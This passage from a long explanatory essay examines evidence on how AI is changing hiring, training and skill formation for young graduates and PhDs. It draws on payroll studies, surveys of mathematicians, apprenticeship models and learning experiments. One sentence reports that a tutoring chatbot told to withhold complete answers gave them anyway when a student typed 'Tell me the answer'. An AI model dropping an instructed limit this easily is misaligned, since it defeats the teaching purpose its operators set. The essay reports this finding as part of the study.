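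The adjustment relies on how occupations responded to interest rate changes before 2020, mainly in industries that make goods, so it could miss the effect of high rates on software firms. The timing is more persuasive, because the gap kept widening until mid-2026 even after rates had peaked and fallen.

Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation for weak junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler found in 2026 that much of the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring disappeared once they accounted for how many jobs people could do from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as payroll records allowed, and the link remained. The two teams used different data, and neither result settles the question.

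Part of the fall in exposed jobs also reversed a pandemic boom. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic. It has since fallen about 30 points, so a little under half of the fall undid the earlier rise.

Adjusting for education changes the estimates most, and it is also the adjustment most relevant to people with doctorates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap for young workers halved to about 9 points. In a second sample, of firms followed since 2021, it fell to about 6 points, a gap that could be due to chance. In occupations where more than 70 per cent of workers have degrees, employment declined overall, and the more exposed occupations did only slightly worse than the less exposed.

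This result has two possible explanations. AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect. Or something else, such as schooling lost in the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Researchers cannot tell from payroll records which explanation is right, and the problem is worst for highly educated occupations, where almost everyone has a degree and almost every job is exposed to AI.

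### Firms that adopt AI, and evidence from other countries

Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger studied individual firms in 2025, using CVs and job advertisements covering about 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to bring generative AI into its operations. From early 2023, adopters' junior employment fell relative to that of other firms, while their senior employment kept rising. Slower hiring was again the cause of the relative fall in junior employment.

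Comparing firms that adopt AI with other firms does not prove that AI was responsible, because a firm trying to cut costs may both buy AI tools and stop recruiting juniors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that it is also hard to measure which firms use AI, and that firms may change their hiring before they adopt it. They cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed college graduates in California, so dismissals may matter in some places as well.

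A policy brief by SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That is early for ChatGPT to have been the cause, since it was available for only the last month of that year.

Evidence from France and Canada suggests smaller effects. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had dropped more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no fall in total employment. Canada's national statistics office found little sign that AI had cut hiring substantially, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Canadian employers had also hired fewer young people for jobs that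 AI barely affects.

In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers' pay and hours two years after ChatGPT's release and ruled out average effects larger than about 2 per cent. Workers changed occupation and took on different tasks, however.

An experiment with licensed German tax advisers gives some idea of why employers might react slowly. *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) surveyed the advisers between November 2024 and April 2025, using more than 80,000 email addresses from the official register. The advisers first guessed how much of the work in four tax occupations a computer could do. A random subset then saw expert estimates from a government research institute, which were 100 per cent for tax clerks, 80 per cent for certified assistants, 62 per cent for tax advisers and 57 per cent for auditors.

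Most advisers had guessed too low. Those who saw the estimates raised their guesses, particularly for the clerks, and expected higher revenue and profits. But they did not change their hiring or dismissal plans, and they posted no fewer vacancies afterwards. Clerks were scarce, and a fixed schedule sets most fees for German tax advice, so a firm whose clerks work faster cannot undercut its rivals and instead gains by serving more clients. A physics consultancy without fixed fees might react differently, and the AI systems of early 2025 were much weaker than today's. Firms that already used AI regularly did plan fewer hires, but also fewer dismissals.

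### Where a new PhD would appear in these figures

Most Americans who earn a doctorate do so at around 30, so hardly any of the 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll records have one. The table gives Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimates for every age group. Each figure is the percentage-point change in employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed fifth, between November 2022 and June 2026.

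| Age group | No adjustment | Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

Only the two figures for the youngest group are statistically significant, and the second only barely. Among firms followed since 2021, the unadjusted fall for people aged 26 to 30 was clearer, at 7.4 points.

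Most new PhDs fall in the rows for ages 26 to 34, where the effects are small. This is only mildly reassuring, because most people in those rows have a bachelor's or master's degree and several years' experience. If banks and software firms stopped hiring new physics PhDs altogether, the average would hardly change, because it covers millions of workers.

The gap between young and older workers does not prove that employers now pay for broad judgement. An engineer with fifteen years' experience has more judgement than a beginner, but she also knows far more about her speciality and about her firm's customers and old software, which Becker would have called specific training. If the firm keeps her and stops recruiting beginners, any of these could be the reason.

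Higher turnover among junior staff can produce a similar gap. Suppose a firm has 100 junior and 100 senior staff, and 30 juniors and 10 seniors leave each year. If it halves its hiring at both levels and promotes nobody, it will have 85 juniors and 95 seniors a year later. The number of juniors falls three times as much, although the firm cut hiring by the same proportion at both levels. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had cut the hiring of young people in exposed jobs below the level needed to replace those who left, and had not done so for other groups. Turnover is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

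They also scored occupations on two indices to find out what kind of knowledge protects workers. The index of codified knowledge, which people can learn from books and courses, is based on the formal education a job requires and on subjects such as mathematics and law. The index of tacit knowledge, which people pick up by practice, is based on work experience and on-the-job training. Employment of beginners grew more slowly where codified knowledge mattered most, and employment of older workers grew faster where tacit knowledge mattered most. The link with codified knowledge disappeared when they compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, but the link with tacit knowledge remained.

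Neither index separates broad training from narrow training. Mathematics is codified and broad, whereas aligning a laser by hand is tacit and narrow. Doctorates also fit the indexes badly, because a job that requires one scores high for codified knowledge, yet doctoral students learn mostly by practice under a supervisor. A doctoral graduate who enters industry at 30 appears on the payroll as a beginner despite five or six years of research. To separate the effects of breadth and depth, economists would need to follow people of the same age in the same occupation, some broadly trained and some narrowly trained, and see whom employers kept and hired.

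### Pay has moved less than hiring

AI could raise experts' pay by removing their simpler tasks or lower it by removing the difficult ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little sign of either effect in ADP records up to June 2026. Base pay grew at nearly the same rate in occupations more and less exposed to AI, at every age.

Average pay can rise simply because a firm stops hiring beginners, who earn less, so the researchers looked separately at people who stayed with one employer and at new recruits. Among those who stayed, pay after inflation grew more slowly in jobs exposed to AI, but the differences were small compared with the gap of about 20 points in employment. Starting pay for young recruits had no clear connection with exposure, while for older recruits it rose a little faster in exposed jobs.

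The ADP records cover basic salaries but not bonuses or company shares, which make up a large part of pay in finance and at technology companies, where many physicists work. The figures would not change if a hedge fund halved its researchers' bonuses.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that gains and losses may be cancelling out, as Autor and Thompson's model allows, or that wages may be slow to adjust. Employers rarely cut the salaries of existing staff, so if AI has made a particular kind of expert less valuable, a firm will probably stop hiring them well before it cuts anyone's pay. Steady pay is therefore poor evidence that a skill has kept its value. The German tax advisers expected larger profits from automation but almost no extra wage growth, which suggests that productivity gains may also be slow to reach employees.

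### Academic posts, research funding and visas

The US Survey of Earned Doctorates identifies PhDs directly, because it asks nearly everyone who completes a research doctorate in the country what they will do next. But a graduate may lack a job offer because of AI, cuts in research grants, or visa rules, and a count of job offers doesn't show which. Data on academic hiring have the same problem.

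*Job market update, fall 2026* (Deal, 2026) counted advertisements for linguistics professorships on the Linguist List, the discipline's main notice board. The count for 1 July to 15 November 2026 was slightly higher than for the same months of 2025, but it was still the third-lowest on record for the start of an academic year, after 2025 and 2020. Numbers had been falling for ten years, mainly in North America and Britain. For most of that decade, language models could not do useful linguistic work, so other causes must account for much of the decline.

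Funding alone can sharply change young scientists' plans. In March 2025, soon after the US government began to change how it funds science, Pierre Azoulay, Raffaella Sadun and Daniela Scur surveyed 916 biomedical PhD students and postdocs at 134 American institutions, according to the Association of American Universities. Their paper, *Before the Exodus*, reports that barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than recalled feeling that way six months earlier. The share who expected to stay in the United States fell by 21 points.

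The respondents described their present and earlier feelings on the same day, and people who are upset may remember the past as better than it was. The researchers wrote to more than 13,000 people, according to Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026), and only about 7 per cent replied. Even so, the fall was large, and the questions concerned a period when AI could do little of a biomedical researcher's work.

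Visa rules affect people with doctorates more than most other graduates, because many doctoral students at American universities come from abroad. In September 2025 the US government introduced a $100,000 charge on many new petitions for the H-1B, the main work visa for foreign graduates. The charge discourages firms from hiring a foreign physicist even if they value her skills, and it might help an American physicist who applies for the same job.

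### Young mathematicians

AI is a more plausible cause of recent pessimism in mathematics. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from about 60 institutions, mostly in the United States, for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*, 69.9 per cent thought they were less likely to continue in academic mathematics than they had been a few months earlier. About 9 per cent thought they were more likely to.

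The question covered the time since mid-July 2026, a period of rapid AI progress in mathematics (Romero, 2026, *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*). Almost everyone replied before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of results produced by its models, and the survey was published on 29 October, before the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Opinions may well have become gloomier since. But the answers came after several startling months, so opinions may also recover once people have had longer to adjust.

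The 70 per cent figure does not show how far estimates fell, since a student whose estimate fell from 50 to 45 per cent counts the same as one whose estimate fell from 50 to 5. In the survey, 81 per cent had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only about 8 per cent had decided to. Most people with doctorates leave academia in any case. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes estimates that, across science and engineering, 53 per cent leave at the end of the PhD, 17 per cent leave after some years of early-career research, and 30 per cent get a permanent post.

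Answering was voluntary, and the researchers do not present their sample as representative. Worried people may have been more likely to take part. *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, an Understanding AI article, draws on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia in the summer of 2026, from famous professors to students about to start their doctorates. Many were optimistic, though professors with permanent posts have less to lose.

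About three-quarters of respondents to an MIT mathematics department survey expected AI to make tenure-track posts harder to get. One respondent's reasoning, reported in DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026), was that a university pays perhaps $40,000 a year for a postdoc and could instead give a professor $2,000 worth of AI. At those prices, a postdoc hired only for research output would have to contribute twenty times as much as the AI to be worth the money. The survey has no data on whether any university has made this substitution. Universities also need people to teach, which should protect some posts for several years.

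Many senior mathematicians expect younger ones to move into explaining proofs that machines have found. More than half of the respondents said they would rather leave than do only that. Some also doubted that anyone would fund such work for long, or thought AI would probably learn to do it. A few had already checked AI-written proofs for professors without pay. Catalini and colleagues argue that pay will move towards people who verify machines' work, but these checkers had not yet seen that happen.

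In October the Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic that will pay for activities including workshops and checking AI-assisted results. One mathematician said the sum would support only a few dozen two-year postdocs.

A survey of intentions is mainly evidence about the supply of mathematicians. If many leave, those who remain will face less competition, and their pay could rise even if demand for them falls somewhat. The risk for a student is that universities will cut posts faster than her competitors leave the field.

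### How new physicists use AI at work

The evidence on physicists is about jobs they already hold. *AI Use Among Physics Degree Recipients* (Mulvey, 2025) adds detail to the American Institute of Physics findings on AI use among the graduates of 2023–24. Its PhD figures come from 263 people who responded the following winter. Those with potentially permanent jobs typically used AI for four purposes, and postdocs for three. They were also more likely than postdocs to use it to develop machine-learning models and to come up with ideas, hypotheses or research questions.

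By early 2025, PhDs outside the postdoc system were using AI to help generate ideas, a task people often expect to keep for themselves. The survey did not measure how good the ideas were. Physics Today reports that new PhDs also used AI for difficult mathematics more often than bachelor's graduates did.

The most common use was still coding. In *How are physicists feeling about AI?* (APS News, 2026), a Virginia Tech postdoc interviewed at a conference in spring 2026 said that a coding task that used to take him four or five hours now took a conversation of 10 to 15 minutes. Chemists and biologists who could hardly program before can use the same tools.

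### Working for AI companies and training their models

The growth of AI has also created jobs for people with doctorates. New physics PhDs were about twice as likely as new bachelor's graduates to be developing AI models. According to Mulvey, employers are looking for AI skills.

It is less clear whether these employers are paying for breadth. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, was a theoretical physicist before he worked on language models, and his habits of mind carried over into the new subject, but he is an extreme case of selection. Many of the new graduates had probably already trained machine-learning models on experimental data during their doctorates, in which case employers were paying for a technique rather than breadth. One respondent in Mulvey's survey, a researcher at a financial institution, was building AI models with methods borrowed from quantum physics, so even some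 narrow knowledge had found a new use.

AI companies hire mathematicians for their specialities too. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked with Claude for about six weeks on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in his own field. The mathematician Colin Defant began a residency at Axiom Math, which builds AI for mathematics, while he was working on *All Quiet on the AI Front* (Defant, Hodges and Kravitz, 2026), an article about undergraduate research that discloses the connection.

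Demand for specialists is clearest among firms that pay experts to train and test AI models. On 31 October 2026, Mercor, which supplies such experts to AI laboratories, posted an advertisement titled *Mathematics Domain Expert* on jobRxiv, a job board for scientists. The company sought a "practicing specialist rather than a generalist", at a salary of $180,000 to $280,000, to find gaps in models' proofs, write reference solutions and design research-level tests.

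Most people hired may earn less than the advertised salary, because the job is part-time contract work, Mercor pays for the work done, and it can end a project early. Candidates need a doctorate, a strong publication record and a senior post such as a university professorship, which excludes almost every new PhD. Mercor also says it cannot take people on an H-1B visa or on STEM OPT, a permit that lets foreign science graduates work in the United States after their studies.

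Another duty is to "turn tacit expert judgment into explicit, teachable criteria". This closely resembles Catalini and colleagues' Codifier's Curse. A specialist may earn well from this work for a few years while helping to build a model that reduces the need for her expertise. People with more general skills face the same risk, since the same contractors also record how to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one.

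A single advertisement cannot show what employers in general want, and the broader evidence is mixed. The German tax advisers expected AI to create new tasks in legal software, compliance checking and writing instructions for AI, most of which need knowledge of both tax and computers. Brüll and colleagues also cite research by Christina Gathmann and others, who found that AI reduced demand for abstract tasks and raised it for demanding routine ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if AI made broad reasoning more valuable.

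In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose that mathematics departments give more weight to broader abilities when hiring, judging candidates more by talks, discussion, oral examination and mentoring. They argue that papers alone no longer prove a person's ability. The change would help mathematicians who understand and explain a subject well compete with those who prove more theorems with a machine's help. They published the proposal in October 2026, too recently for it to have affected many appointments.

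## Can broad judgement be learned without doing the specialised work?

Employers can hire for judgement only if young researchers still acquire it. Until now, most have acquired it as a by-product of technical work. A doctoral student who spends two years debugging a simulation learns both the method and how results go wrong. If AI does the debugging, she may finish the project sooner but learn much less. Her supervisor may have less reason to take her on.

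### How trainees pay for their training

By Becker's reasoning, firms won't pay for general training unless they can recover the cost before the worker leaves. Professional firms recover it by billing clients for the trainee's routine work. A law firm can charge $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract reviews, according to the economist Luis Garicano in Silicon Continent.

Apprentices have little to offer in exchange for training except their labour. *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (Fudenberg and Rayo, 2019) models a trainee who has no savings and can leave at any time. In the model, the employer does best when she works inefficiently hard for little or no pay, a situation probably familiar to many postdocs.

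Garicano calls the breakdown of this bargain the "AI-Becker problem". Once AI reviews the contracts, the junior produces nothing worth selling while she learns, so firms have little reason to train her. He describes a "supervision threshold", above which people know enough to catch AI's mistakes and can use it to do far more work. People below it compete with AI. Juniors used to reach the threshold by doing the tasks that AI now does.

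Doctoral students are in a somewhat safer position, because governments and universities often pay their stipends. Professors still supervise them partly in return for help with research. Academics now routinely get that kind of help from ChatGPT, according to *A PhD is an apprenticeship in research*, a Conversation article that Andrew Pam reposted in March 2026. But universities also expect professors to train students, and many professors enjoy it. Training is less secure in a new PhD's first job at a company, where nobody has a duty to teach her.

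### Garicano and Rayo's model

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, worked out when training someone is still profitable. The answer depends on the expertise leverage ratio, their term for the output of a fully trained graduate divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio exceeds Euler's number (about 2.718), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

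A simplified version of the model shows where e comes from. Suppose a graduate produces X a year, and both sides discount the future at a rate r. The trainee earns nothing until she graduates after T years. She could leave at any time and live on what she can already produce, so the senior has to release knowledge slowly enough that waiting is worth more to her than leaving. With s years of training left, the most she can be allowed to produce is

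X × e^(−rs)

Her output therefore grows at the rate r. The senior keeps all of it. Because it grows exactly as fast as the discount rate shrinks it, each year's output has the same value at the start of training, and the total is

T × X × e^(−rT)

A longer training gives the senior more years of the trainee's work, but the trainee must start with less knowledge and so produces less. The total is largest when T = 1/r. At that length, she starts out producing X/e, about 37 per cent of what she will produce at the end.

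Now suppose that AI can do, at almost no cost, whatever a person producing less than F could do. If F is below X/e, the senior loses nothing, since trainees already started above F. If F is higher, the senior has to teach the trainee up to F before her work is worth anything, and she cannot pay for those lessons. The senior can then sell only the knowledge between F and X, so training shrinks to ln(X/F)/r years.

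At a discount rate of 20 per cent, the best length of training is five years, about as long as a doctorate. Amounts in the table are in thousands of dollars.

| AI's output alone (F) | Graduate's output (X) | Ratio X/F | Years of training | Value to the senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | – | 5.0 | 184 |
| 30 | 100 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 184 |
| 60 | 100 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 153 |
| 90 | 100 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 47 |
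| 60 | 150 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 275 |
| 60 | 200 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 368 |

In the fourth case, nobody will train a graduate who takes up $100,000 worth of the senior's time. This is the "career collapse" that Garicano and Rayo warn of. The fifth case shows that training can still be worthwhile when the ratio is below e, because AI has made the graduate so much more productive that the senior gains more than before, even though training is shorter. Rayo describes this as a race between the floor and the ceiling in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026).

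The ratio probably varies widely within physics. For someone who runs well-posed calculations, it must now be close to 1. It is much higher for Matthew Schwartz, who turned Claude's faulty draft into a sound paper, because the draft was worth very little until an expert corrected it. Kellogg Insight suggests that a company could estimate the ratio by comparing what a highly trained employee produces using AI with what AI produces alone.

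Public money can replace the trainee's lost earnings. Singapore refunds up to 90 per cent of wage costs to firms that provide certified training, according to Silicon Continent. Rayo would prefer that universities bring students above the floor before they start work. He would teach general principles from several disciplines, which he expects to help people direct AI and judge its output.

In this simplified version, routine work pays for the training but teaches the trainee nothing, because she learns everything from the senior. If she learns by doing the routine work, subsidies will not be enough, since a firm could pay her full wages and still produce a poor expert.

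### Who learns from whom

Training could also get worse even if it stays as common. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models people who spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Novices gain tacit knowledge by working beside an expert and become as skilled as that mentor. The best experts have more applicants than places even if they offer no wage. Novices willing to pay for a place can't, because they have no money and no one will lend against knowledge that can't be repossessed.

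When machines take over some routine tasks, output rises at once because the machines do those tasks better and because weaker experts can now produce too, using the novices top experts no longer need. But those novices learn from worse mentors and later become worse mentors themselves.

Suppose a leading physicist with a skill of 10 used to train four students and now needs only two. The other two join a colleague with a skill of 6. If students reach their teacher's skill level, the next generation's average falls from 10 to 8. A count of entry-level jobs would not show this decline, because every student still has a place.

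The effect reverses if automation frees enough of the leading physicist's time. If she can run three projects with two students each, instead of one project with four, she will train six people. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI looks more like displacement, though he acknowledges that direct evidence is scarce. He cites anecdotal reports of graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. The model exaggerates how reliably skill passes from mentor to student, since many great physicists have had ordinary students.

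### Learning with an AI that can do the task

Experiments can examine whether routine work teaches anything. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers, most of them freelance or professional developers, who had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

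The AI group scored about 4 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation. The gap was widest on debugging, the skill people most need for checking AI-written code. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, because some of its members spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

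They also watched the screen recordings to see how people in the AI group had used it.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
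| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better programmers may have asked better questions. Still, the difference between the first and last rows is suggestive, because both groups let the AI write the program but only one then made sure they understood it.

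Larger trials in schools and universities show a similar split. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some Turkish high school pupils a standard chatbot for mathematics practice. The pupils' practice grades rose by 48 per cent, but in a later exam without AI they scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had never had it (Yao, 2026, *When the Scaffold Stays On*). A version that gave hints written by teachers avoided the loss. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of a commercial mathematics platform, reports that the trial covered roughly 1,000 students, and itself links AI to shorter study time and weaker learning.

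Writing proofs is closer to what research mathematicians do. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) studied 153 students in an undergraduate proof course at Carnegie Mellon University. A randomly chosen half got access to AI tools one exam earlier than the rest. Before the others had access, this group scored 2.56 points higher on homework, but they did no better on the next exam, which they took without AI.

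Once everyone had access, students could choose between a tool that commented on a proof only after they had written an attempt and a chatbot. The chatbot was instructed to avoid complete answers, but gave them when a student typed "Tell me the answer". Every 100 extra messages to the chatbot were associated with an exam score about 3 points lower, while use of the feedback tool had no such association. The analysis controlled for earlier grades, but less confident students used the chatbot more, so the association may partly reflect who was already struggling. Chen and colleagues advise against open-ended chatbots as tutors and favour tools that ask for an attempt first.

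Other trials found that AI helped people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Those who could use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test taken immediately afterwards without it, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. A week later they were still 0.21 ahead, though that result was only marginally distinguishable from chance. Excluding students who admitted breaking the rules on the first test reduces the early gain to 0.15. Across 14 other studies, the average gain was 0.19.

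The 9 per cent of AI users who mainly had AI write for them, probably six or seven people, submitted much better essays than students without AI. When they wrote without AI a week later, the whole advantage was gone. Students who used AI to explain things kept most of their gain in test scores.

These trials may conflict partly because their participants had different goals. Contractor and Reyes rewarded students for correct test answers, while Shen and Tamkin paid programmers a flat fee and told them to work as fast as they could. A doctoral student under pressure to publish is closer to the programmers, and her supervisor may well be telling her to hurry.

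Contractor and Reyes also reviewed six experiments that steered learners towards using the same AI tool in different ways. In four of them, pushing people to do more of the thinking raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) reports that a carefully designed AI tutor produced larger immediate gains in undergraduate physics than active-learning classes did. *Coach not crutch* (2025) reports that people who practised writing with AI improved more on a test a day later than people who practised without it, even though they had made less effort.

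Good work done with AI is a poor sign of what a person can do alone. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a strategy game in which two sides compete for 64 discs. Players with AI help finished with about 27 discs, compared with 22 for those without it. But those who did best with help tended to do worse without it. A supervisor has the same difficulty judging from a polished draft what a student can do alone.

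All these trials lasted between an hour and a few months, and most used assistants from 2024 or early 2025. Those assistants responded to questions, so users at least had to work out what to ask. Today's agents can finish a task from a single instruction. Shen and Tamkin expected such tools to reduce learning further.

### Professionals without their AI

People who already have a skill can lose it. After hospitals began using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies, doctors found growths in 22.4 per cent of patients examined without AI, down from 28.4 per cent before, according to research by Budzyń and colleagues that Yao cites. The study compared earlier patients with later ones, so a change in who came for the examination could explain part of the fall.

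Experience seems to protect people in some jobs. David Autor and colleagues ran a three-month randomised trial of AI with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms, according to The Signal, a newsletter about AI. The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), describes a specialised tool for drafting and criticising patent claims. At the end, the lawyers who had used the tool did work without AI that was 0.32 standard deviations better than the others' work.

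The gain was concentrated among senior lawyers. Junior lawyers did not improve on average, but more of them did either very well or very badly. Autor and colleagues suggest that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. If people need a foundation before they can learn from AI, a doctoral student who delegates her work to AI from her first week may never build one.

Law students in Minnesota who used AI in the early stages of a legal project still benefited from it after they lost access, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, said the result surprised them. He was more worried about students who use AI to revise their work, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. The students in the study were upper-level and had already learned to read cases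 and ask follow-up questions.

Yao followed practice for much longer, using the records of 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. He could not see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick corrections. Among ordinary users, stronger signs of AI use were associated with slightly slower improvement after ChatGPT's release, about 6 per cent less than the average gain. Among those who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI, the link was weaker and could have been due to chance.

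Yao's explanation is that the contests select people who use AI to practise harder. His measure is rough, though, because a programmer who solves more problems on the first attempt may just have improved or chosen easier problems.

### Directing AI as a way to learn

Some scientists reply that technical drill was always a poor way to teach judgement. *Free the PhD*, an essay by a former life-science faculty member who writes as pracheeac, argues that doctoral students spend most of their time on reading and routine work and get only a handful of chances to decide which problem matters. Qualifying exams are meant to test strategic thinking, but almost nobody fails them. If AI brought students to the edge of a field in weeks instead of years, they could practise choosing problems repeatedly.

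Arithmetic partly supports the essay. Suppose a student predicts whether each of her projects will work. If she finishes two and is right both times, she has learned little about her judgement, because a coin would do as well one time in four. A coin would match eight correct predictions out of 12 about one time in five, but 35 out of 50 only about one time in 300. AI could make it possible to finish 50 small projects within a doctorate.

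More attempts help only if the student can tell why each one failed. When a project run by AI produces nothing, the idea may have been bad, or the agent may have made a mistake she did not notice. A student who confuses the two will keep learning the wrong lesson, however many projects she runs. One reader of *Free the PhD*, an early-career researcher, worried about this after seeing language models cite papers that do not exist. AI also cannot speed up some of the feedback, because whether a direction was worth pursuing may depend on what other physicists do with it over the next ten years.

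The trials show that people can learn a good deal from work they have not done themselves. In *Coach not crutch*, people who only saw a cover letter written by AI did as well on a later test as people who had practised with the tool. The two programmers who had AI write their code and then questioned it got the best quiz scores. Physics students have always learned from worked solutions, and an AI assistant that explains each line improves on these.

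Schwartz's project fits both views, because he judged Claude's calculation without doing the algebra but drew on a career of similar work. Nobody has yet shown that people can learn to judge such work just by checking it. Rousse and Scapini, in the *Journal of Expertise*, describe a new type of expert who vouches for work they may be unable to do. They doubt that the supply of such experts is secure, since AI seems to be eroding the junior jobs where people developed that judgement.

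Robotic surgery has already created a version of this problem. It let the senior surgeon at the console do most of the operation alone, so trainees had less to do. According to research by Matthew Beane, summarised by Yao, the approved way of learning stopped working and trainees were left to find other ways to practise, which some did.

Universities could instead separate the work that builds judgement from the work that merely takes time. In *Writing Is Not Thinking*, the economist Johan Fourie similarly argues that institutions should protect the practice that builds judgement but remove the language barriers that keep good evidence out. His example is a historian with two explanations for an archive, only one of which fits an awkward document. A machine could polish her prose without harm, but she needs to practise weighing the two explanations.

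For a physicist, the equivalent might be to derive one important result by hand, write one simulation from scratch and let AI do the next ten. According to Yao, an MIT committee suggested something similar for taught courses in 2026, with students free to use AI on assignments if the main assessment prohibited it. The assessment would give them a reason to learn from the AI's answers, much as the test did for Contractor and Reyes's students, but most years of a doctorate have no such exam.

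### What would settle the question

These trials tested whether people could later do, without AI, a task that AI does well. None of them measured research judgement. Employers are more likely to care whether a person can improve on AI's output, so the most useful test would let everyone use AI.

Researchers could randomly assign new doctoral students to one of three ways of working: doing most technical work by hand, attempting each step before asking AI, or delegating it from the start. Two years later, each student would receive AI-written papers, some in her own speciality and some in a neighbouring one, containing errors like the one Schwartz found. She would also predict which of several proposed projects would succeed, and the researchers would later check her predictions against the results.

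If the students who worked by hand found more errors, even when they had AI to help, the case for the traditional apprenticeship would be strong. If the students who attempted each step before using AI did just as well, much of the traditional labour would be unnecessary. If those who delegated everything finished many more projects and made better predictions, *Free the PhD* would be right about how people learn to choose problems. And if none of the three groups did better than the AI working alone, how they trained would hardly matter for their pay.

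Such a trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose one group finds 60 per cent of the errors and another 45 per cent. If each student had one error to find, researchers would need about 170 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. No physics department takes on that many doctoral students, so several would have to take part. Giving each student a dozen errors to find would considerably reduce the number of students needed.

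Testing the economic models requires other evidence. Garicano and Rayo's model predicts that firms will shorten training before they abandon it, so vacancy counts would miss the early shortening. To test Ide's model, economists would have to track where junior workers go and how good their mentors are.

The main obstacle to answering this question is time. Students who started in 2027 would finish in the early 2030s, having trained on AI systems that were no longer in use. Autor's junior patent lawyers may provide an earlier answer, because some have already gained and others have fallen behind. Researchers could test them again in two or three years to learn whether the second group has caught up.

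## Is breadth or depth the better bet when nobody knows how far AI will go?

Students choosing a doctorate now can't wait for such a trial. They have to commit five or six years without knowing which parts of research AI will still do badly when they finish. Some of the people who advise them recommend breadth, some depth, and some question whether it makes sense to plan a long academic career at all.

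### Generalists who collect what AI lacks

Simon Johnson, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, told the Financial Times in June 2026 that a general-purpose technology requires "general-purpose nerds". *As AI creates more entrepreneurs and a skills mismatch, Gen Z faces* (Ma, 2026) reports his description of such a person's week. She masters the latest AI over the weekend and interviews people face to face on Monday and Tuesday. On Wednesday she reads a 50-year-old book that nobody has digitised and works out how to use it. She runs a podcast on Thursday and writes a one-page memo for a minister on Friday.

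Johnson's generalist offers a better case for breadth than the usual one, because she gathers information that AI doesn't have and turns it into advice while it is still useful. She also loses little when AI takes over one technique, because she never depended on any technique for long.

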